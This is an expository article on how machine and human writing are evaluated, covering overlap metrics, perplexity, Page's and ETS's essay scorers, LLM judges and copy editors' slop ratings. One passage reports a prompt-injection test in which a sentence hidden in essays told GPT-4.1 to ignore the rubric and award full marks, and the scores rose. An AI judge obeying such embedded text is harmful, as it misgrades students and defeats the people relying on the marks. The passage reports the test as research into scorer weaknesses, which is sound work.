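A reference is most useful when good answers have to resemble each other. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, reports that word overlap works better for translation and question answering than for dialogue and summarization, where studies found little or no correlation with human judgments. A translator must keep the meaning of the original, which limits word choice, and an answer that is just a name limits it further. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, simple overlap metrics ranked systems almost as people did when the questions were about text, probably because so many answers were names.

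Even in these fields, the metrics are better at ranking systems than at judging single texts, which *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) describes as the common finding in machine translation. Literary translation is harder still because a translator also has to reproduce a style. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025), people who picked the best and worst of several versions identified the published human translations 80% to 100% of the time, while automatic metrics did so at most 20% of the time.

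Low overlap can still be a useful warning in tasks with a narrow range of answers. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites earlier findings that overlap metrics give low scores to bad outputs but fail to give high scores to good ones. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the text but not enough to reject it.

### Correct but badly written

Accuracy-based metrics measure whether the content is right. The strictest, exact match, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works for dates and multiple-choice answers, but it would give every essay or story a 0.

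Longer texts need a factuality check. A person or a language model splits the text into separate claims and checks whether a trusted source supports each one. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that are supported.

A short news item might say that a bridge closes on Monday, that bridges carry traffic, that repairs keep bridges safe and that many people rely on bridges. All four claims are true, so its precision is 100%. A second item might give the closing date, the reopening date, the reason, the detour, the bus changes and the cost, but get the cost wrong. Its precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, although it is much more useful to a driver.

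A checklist of facts the item should contain would expose the omissions in the generic version. But neither the checklist nor factual precision measures organization, so shuffling the sentences of either item wouldn't change its score. They don't measure clichés or clumsy sentences either. In Shaib and colleagues' study of slop, copy editors tagged faults such as irrelevance and repetition, which can both occur in true sentences.

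Correctness is still part of quality in informational writing. If the second item had the detour wrong instead of the cost, it would misdirect drivers, and no editor would call it good, however clear its prose. Evaluators of news, essays or explanations therefore need to check the facts as well as judge the writing. To study the writing alone, some researchers compare pairs of texts that don't differ in grammar, facts or length.

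An LLM judge that recognizes fluent text may not recognize errors. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared several LLM judges with human ratings. On the logical correctness of answers, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, and Llama 3 70B's at 0.34. All the judges except GPT-4 Turbo mostly gave high scores, even to answers that were logically wrong. These models are from 2024, and stronger ones probably catch more errors. The researchers suggest that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade the solution.

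### Novelty and predictability

Some metrics need neither a reference nor a fact check. One of them, n-gram novelty, is based on the popular idea that creative writing contains phrases nobody has used before. It is meant to measure creativity by searching huge collections of text for each phrase.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They recruited 26 professional writers, many through master's programmes in creative writing, and had three of them read each passage of about 400 words. Half the passages came from *New Yorker* stories and half from OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense alone, made sense in context and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

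About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 produced one such phrase, describing blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording may be new, but that doesn't make it good. About 24% of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" uses ordinary words in a common order, but a writer praised it for what it foreshadowed in the story.

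The 91% is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems, because raters judged an expression novel in only about 7% of all ratings, so most expressions would fail the test however one selected them. The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. The more serious problem is that in the OLMo models' passages, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to make sense in context. There was no such relationship in the human passages. Training a model towards n-gram novelty might therefore lead it to write more expressions that don't make sense.

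Combining novelty and quality in one metric still leaves the problem of how to score quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* takes the harmonic mean of the share of unseen n-grams and a quality score, so a text with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for quality gets only 0.18. The quality score has to come from a separate measure.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, perplexity is 10. More predictable text has lower perplexity. Murugadoss and colleagues used perplexity, without any prompt, as a measure of quality and compared it with prompted judges on eight datasets, including the HANNA stories, that covered 34 criteria. On criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, while the prompted judges' ratings correlated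 at 0.44.

| Criterion or dataset | Perplexity | Prompt with full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| HANNA stories, all criteria | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Perplexity's average lead over prompting is partly due to one odd result, a correlation of 1.00 with ratings of harmlessness. A correlation that high usually means there were very few distinct ratings to predict. Perplexity's leads on readability and fluency are more believable, but it doesn't lead on stories or insight. The figures are also averages over several models, most of them weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge overall.

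These two lines of research interpret nearly the same statistic in opposite ways. Saakyan and colleagues calculated n-gram novelty as a kind of perplexity, with probabilities from phrase counts, and treated high values as a possible sign of creativity. Murugadoss and colleagues treated predictable text as better. Both can be partly right, because unpredictable text includes fresh metaphors as well as garbled sentences, and predictable text includes clichés as well as clear sentences. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026) concludes that perplexity reflects fluency more than novelty. Perplexity could help find broken sentences in weak writing, but choosing the most predictable of several fluent drafts might mean choosing the most generic.

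For reasons like these, the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends developing measures of individual narrative attributes instead of a single benchmark for narrative quality.

### A reference as a standard of comparison

References may still help in evaluating stories if the stories don't have to resemble them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*. An LLM judge compared a machine-written story with a *New Yorker* story that had the same plot and decided which was better. A story could therefore score well even if it departed from the reference.

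The expert ratings came from *Art or Artifice*, in which ten creative writers assessed stories with 14 yes/no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned. In Li and colleagues' method, the judge compared each candidate story with the *New Yorker* story on every test, once in each order, using five levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The candidate passed a test if it was, on average, no more than slightly worse than the *New Yorker* story, and its final score was the number of tests it passed.

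With Claude 3.5 as the judge, pairwise accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and the average Spearman correlation with the experts' rankings rose from 0.14 to 0.49. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 72%, and the accuracy of Qwen2 72B, an open model, rose from 58% to 61%.

The test had only 36 pairs, from 12 plots with three machine-written stories each, so Claude 3.5's improvement amounts to four more correct pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval around 75% would run from about 61% to 89%. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that worked best on these same stories. With a pass mark one point higher or lower, Claude 3.5's correlation fell to 0.37 or 0.20.

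Much of the gain may have come from the new prompt's instruction to analyse the stories before giving a verdict, rather than from the reference. Claude 3.5 reached a correlation of 0.45 with the instruction alone and 0.42 with the reference alone, compared with 0.49 for the full method. Either change alone produced most of the improvement, and asking for an analysis is cheaper because it doesn't require a professional story for every plot.

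The second dataset had five storylines with ten texts each, and GPT-4's stories served as the references because they had the highest human ratings. The method left GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy unchanged at 78% and raised Qwen2 72B's from 72% to 78%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour the reference's style, and that it can't rank candidates that are all far worse than the reference, because they would all fail every test.

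## Student essays: feature regressions and LLM judges against trained markers

Good school essays can differ from a model answer, but examination boards hold thousands of essays that trained markers have scored. Researchers have fitted linear feature models to such marks since the 1960s, and they now compare LLM judges' scores with markers' scores too.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. His 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguished trins from proxes. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

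For the first trial, at least four teachers independently rated the overall quality of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program counted 30 proxes, and a regression gave each prox a weight. The weights apply to standardized values, so the 0.32 for length means that if two essays differ only in length, and one is a standard deviation longer, its predicted score is 0.32 standard deviations higher.

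| Prox | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |

The count of common words correlates strongly with the ratings but has little weight, probably because common words are short and the word-length features already contain most of the same information.

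The weighted sum correlated with the ratings at 0.71 on the essays Page had used to fit the weights. For a harder test, he fitted the weights to 138 essays and scored 138 by other students. He then printed the correlations between five judges (four teachers and the computer) and asked which one was the computer. All ten correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61. Whichever judge was the computer, its average correlation with the teachers was between 0.50 and 0.57, about the same as a teacher's. A perfect judge's average would have been about 0.73, so the computer reached roughly 70% to 80% of the maximum.

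Critics told Page that a computer might grade spelling and punctuation but never originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The table shows how well the same 30 proxes predicted each trait, after Page corrected for the number of proxes and the unreliability of the ratings.

| Trait | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.78 |
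| Creativity | 0.78 |
| Style | 0.77 |
| Mechanics | 0.69 |
| Organization | 0.64 |

Page's program predicted teachers' ratings of creativity as well as their ratings of any other trait, even though it could not detect original ideas. It probably succeeded because pupils with large vocabularies who write a lot also tend to impress teachers as creative. It predicted ratings of organization least well, which makes sense because, as Page acknowledged, it made little use of word order.

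### E-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organization, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that replaced more than 60 features with ten.

Four of the features measure errors or weaknesses in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammatical errors, the program learns how often pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech occur in a large collection of edited text, then looks for pairs in the essay that are much rarer than expected. It adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Adding one avoids a statistical problem with essays that have no errors, but it also favours longer essays. Before the logarithm, the error rate of a flawless essay is 0.01 if it has 100 words and 0.0025 if it has 400.

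Two more features depend on a program that divides the essay into parts such as thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organization score measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan, with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. The development score is based on the average length of the parts. The remaining four features measure word rarity, word length, and how closely the vocabulary matches that of essays at each score level on the same topic.

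E-rater standardizes the ten feature values, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human marker's scores. The weights can come from a regression or from experts' opinions about what should count. On average, organization and development get the largest weights, while the two features that compare vocabulary with other essays on the topic account for only 15% of the total weight.

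Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, each scored from 1 to 6 by two trained markers. In nine of ten testing programmes, e-rater agreed with the second marker at least as often as the first marker did. The exception was a task in the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT) that asks candidates to criticize a flawed argument. One fixed set of weights did about as well as weights fitted separately to each topic.

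Almost 2,000 of the students wrote two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the averages of two human markers' scores for each essay correlated at 0.58. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and a human score on the other was 0.97. Attali and Burstein conclude that e-rater and human markers measure almost the same thing.

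That conclusion is too strong, because the 0.97 shows only that e-rater and the markers would rank students in nearly the same order over many essays. Attali and Burstein cite an older study in which a multiple-choice test of written English had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with real writing tasks. If a test that involves no writing can rank students that well, a high correlation doesn't establish that e-rater measures what makes an essay good.

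### Why a weighted sum predicts expert ratings

The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation for why such crude formulas do so well, based on predictions in other fields. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he argued that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, whereas a formula combines information the same way every time.

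In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

The exact weights often matter little. If two features X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.50, the two sums correlate at 0.93. Many essay features are positively correlated, which helps explain why e-rater's fixed weights worked as well as fitted ones. Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases for each feature before preferring fitted weights to equal ones. Page had fewer than five essays per feature in his harder test, but his formula's scores still correlated with teachers' scores about as well as the teachers' scores correlated with each other.

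The formula also doesn't have to work the way an expert thinks, so it can use features that no teacher calculates, such as the standard deviation of word length. Dawes calls a model paramorphic if it reproduces a judge's decisions without reproducing the reasoning behind them. Such a model works if each feature tends to push the score in one direction, whatever the values of the others.

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can predict outcomes better than the expert, because it leaves out the expert's inconsistency. Dawes describes a study in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures. Their predictions correlated with the grades at 0.33 on average, but formulas fitted to those predictions reached 0.50. A formula that weighted the ten measures equally reached 0.60.

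However, essay scoring differs from these cases in two ways. Dawes could show that formulas beat experts because grades and survival times exist independently of the experts' predictions, but an essay-scoring formula usually has to predict the experts' own ratings. Also, doctors did the difficult work of examining the biopsies, whereas in essay scoring a program examines the essays and can miss a bad argument even if it combines its counts perfectly.

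### Feature models and LLMs on the same exam essays

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared feature models and LLM judges on Estonian essays. Ninth-graders wrote 781 of the essays and twelfth-graders wrote 764, all in a spring 2024 trial of a digital exam. Two assessors had scored each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories, for a maximum of 27 points.

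The researchers fitted feature models to predict the average of the two assessors' scores in the five categories that concern language and formatting. They extracted 108 features: 53 grammatical, 20 lexical, 12 surface features such as word and paragraph length, and 23 based on corrections by spelling and grammar tools. They split the essays into ten parts and tested each model on every part after fitting it to the other nine.

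For comparison, they gave LLMs the essay and the rubric, one category at a time, without scored examples. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the ninth-grade essays, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the twelfth-grade essays.

The feature models matched or beat the LLMs on mean absolute error. Their errors were smallest, at around 0.4 points, for vocabulary and formatting in both grades and for punctuation and syntax in the ninth grade. Errors were largest for orthography and morphology (spelling and word forms) in both grades. The feature models' advantage was clearest in punctuation, orthography and formatting, especially in the twelfth grade. The table shows how often their predictions fell within the range of the two assessors' scores.

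| Category | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 70% | 68% |
| Syntax | 66% | 64% |
| Punctuation | 64% | 62% |
| Orthography and morphology | 55% | 51% |
| Structuring and formatting | 56% | 61% |

The punctuation model for each grade used only three features, and the most useful was how often a grammar tool inserted a missing punctuation mark. The vocabulary models used measures such as word variety, average word length and the proportion of rare words. Linear models did best for syntax in both grades and for vocabulary in ninth grade. Support vector regression and random forests, which can also fit curved relationships, did best in the other cases. But in every category, other models came within 0.01 to 0.04 points of the best one, so the choice of method probably mattered less than the features.

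The comparison favours the feature models in several ways. They could predict any decimal, while the LLMs had to give whole numbers. If the assessors give 1 and 2, the target is 1.5, and an LLM is wrong by at least half a point. If assessors differed by one point on 40% of essays, even a perfect LLM judge would have an average error of 0.2. Karjus and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in output probably lowered the feature models' errors. They also chose the best models on the same essays they used to report the results. Each feature model learned from about 700 scored essays, whereas the LLMs had only instructions. A school with a new exam and no scored essays could therefore use only the LLM.

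The study also had no feature models for the other four categories: the title and introduction, use of sources, argumentation, and the conclusion. It therefore shows that feature models are good at scoring how correct and varied the language is, but not that they can score a whole essay.

On total scores, GPT-4o and o4-mini did best in the ninth grade, with average errors of about 2.7 points out of 27. In the twelfth grade, Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 3.35 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 4.97. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's error came from scoring too high, by 4.68 points on average. A stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.27.

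About two-thirds of GPT-4o's and o4-mini's total scores for ninth-graders' essays fell within the human range, but Karjus and colleagues define this range generously. The bottom is the sum of the lower of the two assessors' scores in each category, and the top is the sum of the higher scores. If both assessors give an essay 14 points in total, but each scores three categories one point higher than the other does, the range runs from 11 to 17.

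Human marking of the real exam is also inconsistent. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 twelfth-grade essays needed a third marker because the first two differed by more than 30%. Students appealed 96 results, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher score.

### LLM judges that mark too low

GPT-4.1 scored the Estonian twelfth-graders' essays too high, but newer judges scored a set of English essays too low. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) in September and October 2026. They used several datasets, including 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection written by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions.

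The researchers tested three LLM judges and two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The researchers added Decider in October. The table shows results for the version of each decision model that chooses one level.

| Evaluator | Same level as human label | Average difference from label, in levels |
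|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | −1.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | −0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% | −1.16 |
| Jev | 13.4% | −1.25 |
| Decider | 47.1% | −0.46 |

The two human raters agreed 51.4% of the time. When the three LLMs and Jev differed from the human label, they rated lower in 96.9% to 99.5% of cases. 36.3% of the human labels were at level 4 or 5, but none of these four evaluators gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time.

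Rounding slightly exaggerates how low the LLM judges scored the essays. Each label is the average of two ratings, and the researchers rounded up the 46.8% of averages that fell exactly between two levels. Compared with the unrounded averages, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores were still 1.04 levels too low and Gemini's 0.54.

The judges did worst on grammar, where GPT-5.6 Luna matched the label on 1.6% of essays and Gemini on 19.0%. They did best on cohesion, where Luna matched on 44.6% and Gemini on 39.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters had learned what to expect from this group of students. In the rubric, level 3 for grammar means "some errors", and a rater who has read hundreds of learners' essays knows how many errors that is. The cohesion levels mention things a judge can look for, such as transitional words. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers didn't test whether sample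 essays for each level would help the judges.

Adding one level to every score removes most of the constant error. The three LLMs and Jev then match the human label on 46.8% to 59.6% of judgments, about as often as the two raters match each other. But the researchers chose this shift after seeing the results. A school would have to choose the shift using some marked essays and test it on others.

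Adding a constant to every score can't fix compression, the tendency to give good and bad essays similar scores. When the human label rises by one level, these evaluators' scores rise by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average. At a rise of 0.4 per level, essays with labels of 2 and 5 would get average scores 1.2 levels apart, and adding one to both wouldn't change that gap. Gemini scored the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels too low and the strongest 1.09 too low. Adding one level to its scores would make them about 0.4 too high for the weakest group and 0.1 too low for the strongest, if no score hits the top of the scale. Stretching the scores would restore the spread but would also magnify the judge's other errors.

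The shift also leaves the order of the essays unchanged, apart from ties at the top of the scale. Jev's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with the mean of the two raters' scores, the same as the correlation between the raters. But a perfect judge would reach about 0.81 against that mean, so the ranking could improve a lot. Quadratic weighted kappa rose to between 0.31 and 0.48 after the shift, still below the 0.50 between the two raters.

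The Decider doesn't fit the pattern. Another version, which averages over the levels instead of choosing one, matched the label on 51.0% of judgments without adjustment, and adding a level lowered this to 41.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why it did so much better. GPT-4.1 was too generous in Estonia and most of these judges were too harsh, so no standard correction would work for every exam, and each new combination of judge, rubric and students needs its own sample of human marks.

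### Comparative judgement in schools

Comparative judgement avoids the problem of scale, because judges only have to say which of two essays is better. Many judges compare pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay. In a common version, the probability that essay A beats essay B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of essays A and B. If A scores one unit higher than B, it should win 73% of the time, and if it scores two units higher, 88%. The software finds the scores that best fit all the results, so teachers don't have to compare every possible pair.

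No More Marking, a company that sells this service to schools, has used AI judges for about a year. Its director of education, Daisy Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Chris Wheadon, report in their April 2026 article *The black box of AI assessment* that two people agree on about 85% of comparisons of children's creative writing, and that the AI judges agree with people on 82% to 83%.

If all pairs are equally hard and teachers agree with each other 85% of the time, each teacher picks the consensus essay about 92% of the time. A judge that always picked the consensus essay would therefore agree with a teacher about 92% of the time. The AI judges agreed with teachers 82% to 83% of the time, so on the same assumption they pick the consensus essay about 89% of the time, slightly less often than a teacher. If some pairs are harder than others, the highest possible agreement with a teacher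 is below 92%, and the AI judges are closer to it. The figures also depend on how different the essays in each pair are, but Christodoulou and Wheadon don't report this or the number of comparisons.

The company also ran what it calls a natural experiment. It split schools between AI and human judges, then measured how strongly pupils' results in one session correlated with their results in the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the correlations as "remarkably similar" but give no figures and don't say how they assigned the schools.

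Even with figures, this would be weak evidence that the AI judges measure writing quality, because a poor measure can also be stable. In Page's study, when students wrote two essays about a month apart, the essays' lengths correlated at 0.55 and their average word lengths at 0.62. In another of the company's checks, the AI judges' scores for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 rose quickly and then more slowly, as expected. But older children also write more, so a judge that rewarded length might produce a similar curve.

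The agreement with teachers is more informative. Christodoulou also reads the essays on which AI and human judges disagree most. She attributes most of these disagreements to human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The company usually has AI make 90% of the judgments and people 10%, with people seeing each piece of writing twice.

### Independent tests and public examinations

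Researchers who don't sell marking services have reported less encouraging results. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), psychologists and AI researchers tested three leading systems on more than 750 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. The systems included the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026. They gave essays the same degree class (such as a first or a 2:1) as the human examiners between 35% and 65% of the time.

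A low match rate could partly reflect disagreement between examiners, so the pattern of errors is more informative. The systems scored the best essays too low and the worst too high, the same compression that Rao and Callison-Burch found in school essays. The systems also gave higher marks to longer essays with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. Page and ETS built such features into their formulas, and the LLMs seem to reward them without being instructed to.

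The Cambridge results are compatible with No More Marking's. A system can usually pick the better of two children's stories and still assign the wrong degree class to a psychology essay, where the mark also depends on subject knowledge.

Examinations vary in how much they rely on automated scoring. By 2006, the GMAT used e-rater as a second marker alongside a human, and the English test PTE Academic is scored entirely by machine, according to Karjus and colleagues. In England, AI can't be the only marker for regulated qualifications. Williamson (2026) restates this rule in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator Ofqual, but sees promise in using AI to check human marking. For Estonia, Karjus and colleagues propose keeping human markers responsible for final grades, partly because the EU's AI Act classifies automated assessment in education as high-risk.

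Williamson also compares traditional feature models with LLMs. With a feature model, experts can fully explain a mark, and the same essay gets the same mark every time, but neither is guaranteed with an LLM. However, a feature model can learn the biases of the markers who scored its training essays. An LLM judge that works from a prompt avoids this, though it may have biases from the data it was trained on.

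### Length, nonsense essays and effects on teaching

Agreement with markers isn't enough to make a score valid. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program that only counts words can agree with markers almost as well as markers agree with each other. In a timed exam, students who know more and write more easily tend to produce longer essays, so length predicts quality. Length stops predicting quality once students know that it counts. With Page's weights, padding an essay until it was two standard deviations longer would raise its predicted score by about 0.64 standard deviations, even if the padding added no ideas.

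Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. Several commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave its essays high marks.

Defenders of automated scoring reply that real candidates rarely submit nonsense and that people also reward length. Education Week (1995) reported a test of Page's program on 1,314 essays from a licensing exam for teachers. Page conceded that the proxes weren't the qualities themselves but said they "do a good job". ETS added separate programs that flag suspicious essays instead of scoring them. A human second marker, as on the GMAT, should also catch obvious nonsense, though perhaps not ordinary padding.

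A more basic criticism is that the features have little to do with good writing. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, object that scoring programs usually choose and weight features by statistics alone, without a theory of what makes writing good. To address this, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten writing experts suggest weights for e-rater's features. This makes the scores easier to defend, but Dawes's work suggests that changing the weights may not change the scores much. And if the average length of a paragraph's parts is a poor measure of development, giving it a different weight won't make it a better one.

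Comparing the scores with other evidence of a student's writing ability is more useful. Attali and Burstein cite two studies that did this. In one, scores from a rival program, IntelliMetric, correlated with teachers' assessments and a multiple-choice writing test about as well as human essay scores did. In the other, e-rater's scores correlated somewhat less well with outside measures of writing than human scores did. By this standard, automated scores contain information about writing ability, but e-rater's contain less than a human marker's.

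Unlike feature models, LLM judges may follow instructions inserted in an essay. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to 100 ninth-grade essays that told GPT-4.1 to ignore the rubric and give full marks. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27, and the average gain was 6.43. Their prompt had no protection against this trick, which a human reader would spot immediately. Christodoulou says she can't find a way to trick No More Marking's AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark, though the company still plans to test them with deliberate attacks.

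A student could also write exactly what the rubric rewards. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays using a version of the rubric as guidance. GPT-4.1 then marked the essays and gave 19 of them full marks. Among 764 student essays, one human marker gave full marks seven times and the other twice, never to the same essay. No human marked the generated essays, so they may be excellent, or GPT-4.1 may overrate its own writing.

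Once teachers know what a scorer rewards, they may teach it. E-rater's organization score gives no extra credit for a fourth main point and penalizes an essay that develops only one, however well. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that if AI rewards long-winded writing, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. Williamson adds that exams might come to test a narrower range of skills. Human markers with a rigid rubric can have the same effect, and Christodoulou and Wheadon say they have yet to answer whether automated scoring makes it worse. Their human judgments could help, because if pupils learn to write in ways that AI judges reward but teachers dislike, the AI and human judgments should start to differ more often.

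## Copy editors' judgments of AI slop: both evaluators tested on the same texts

Copy editors have no mark scheme for slop, so Shaib and colleagues first asked what people mean by the word. They then had professional editors judge a set of texts, and tested both linear feature models and LLM judges against those judgments. They released the study in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

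### Seven kinds of fault

The researchers surveyed 19 experts: six in natural language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two in engineering, two in linguistics and one in philosophy. They drew up a list of 11 faults from the experts' definitions of slop and later merged them into seven codes. The table also shows how well the editors agreed on each code in the news articles.

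| Code | What the editor marks | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't suit the question or the rest of the text | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Bias | One-sided or over-general claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.11 | 0.51 |
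| Coherence | Poor organization that makes the text hard to follow | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Tone | A voice that doesn't suit the context, unnatural phrasing, wordiness or jargon | −0.11 | 0.20 |

Three copy editors applied the codes. In one text, all three marked as irrelevant an account of how Roman physicians treated wounded gladiators. In another, all three marked a quotation comparing climate change to steroids, because it is attributed to a real scientist but isn't his. Both passages use sound grammar and ordinary vocabulary, so a program that counts features of the prose would have little evidence of either problem.

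The news articles came from an earlier study by Russell and colleagues. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro had written them from the headlines of real articles in eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The other texts were short question-answering passages based on MS MARCO, a public dataset.

The editors' guide warned that a text they recognized as AI-written wasn't necessarily slop. They could also mark faults in a text and still answer "no" when asked whether it was slop, if the faults were minor, and they seem to have done this often. They labeled 34% of texts as slop, but in one set of articles they marked structural problems in 55% and tone problems in 56%.

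### How far the editors agreed

Each of the three pairs of editors agreed on the yes/no label about as often as expected by chance (κ = −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11). If each editor called 34% of texts slop, two editors labelling at random would agree on 55% of texts, and these κ values would correspond to agreement on about 50% to 60%.

Sampling error could account for some of this. Judging by their percentages, one agreement table appears to cover 44 news articles and another 55 texts. With 44 texts, a κ near zero is uncertain by about ±0.3. In *SlopBench*, a later benchmark of AI writing, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) cite a wider range of κ for the same editors, from −0.15 to 0.29, with AC1 between 0.12 and 0.42. These figures presumably come from an earlier version of the study, but they still indicate weak agreement.

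One editor seems to have caused much of the disagreement. The table of pairwise agreement gives the share of texts in which each code occurs, and its figures for density make sense if a text counts when either editor in the pair used the code. On that reading, the first two editors each used the density code on at most 7% of the texts, while the third used it on at least 43%. On factuality, κ was 0.51 between the first two editors but only 0.01 and 0.02 between each of them and the third. The average over the three pairs therefore understates how much the first two editors agreed on factual errors.

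Agreement about passages looks much better. Shaib and colleagues calculated what share of one editor's highlighted characters another editor had also highlighted, and the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. But their method gives a pair of editors a score of 1.0 for every text in which neither highlighted anything. If two editors left the same 60% of texts unmarked, and only a quarter of one editor's highlighting overlapped with the other's in the remaining 40%, their average would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, which is within the published range. The editors may therefore agree mainly about which texts need no marks.

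### Predicting the label from the editors' own marks

Shaib and colleagues ran two kinds of regression. One predicted the slop label from the editors' marks. It can show which faults are associated with the label, but it can't replace an editor, because an editor has to find the faults first.

Across all the texts, each of the seven codes had a positive, statistically significant weight. Relevance had the largest, at 0.06, followed by density and tone at 0.05. Shaib and colleagues take this as support for their list of faults, but the guide told editors to highlight passages only after they had called a text slop. Editors who follow that instruction will mark more faults in texts they call slop whatever the list contains, so the weights are weaker support for the list than they seem.

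In news, the significant codes were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, while factuality and structure were the strongest predictors in the question-answering passages. A reader who wants an answer can forgive flat prose if the answer is right, and a short passage has little room for padding or digressions. An evaluator fitted to news might therefore weight the wrong faults when scoring answers.

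### Predicting the label from automatic features

The second kind of regression is the linear feature model proper, where a program measures the texts and no editor's marks go in. Shaib and colleagues tried three sets of features:

- Lexical features include the proportion of words that occur only once, the distribution of word lengths and the frequency of each punctuation mark.
- Syntactic features include the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree, and the length of noun phrases.
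- Automatic metrics stand in for particular codes. For example, how unpredictable the words are to GPT-2, an early language model, stands in for density, and how far a file of the text can be compressed stands in for repetition.

Relevance, coherence and tone, three of the five codes that predicted slop in news, had no reliable automatic metric. The feature models therefore had no direct measure of relevance, the strongest predictor in the other regression.

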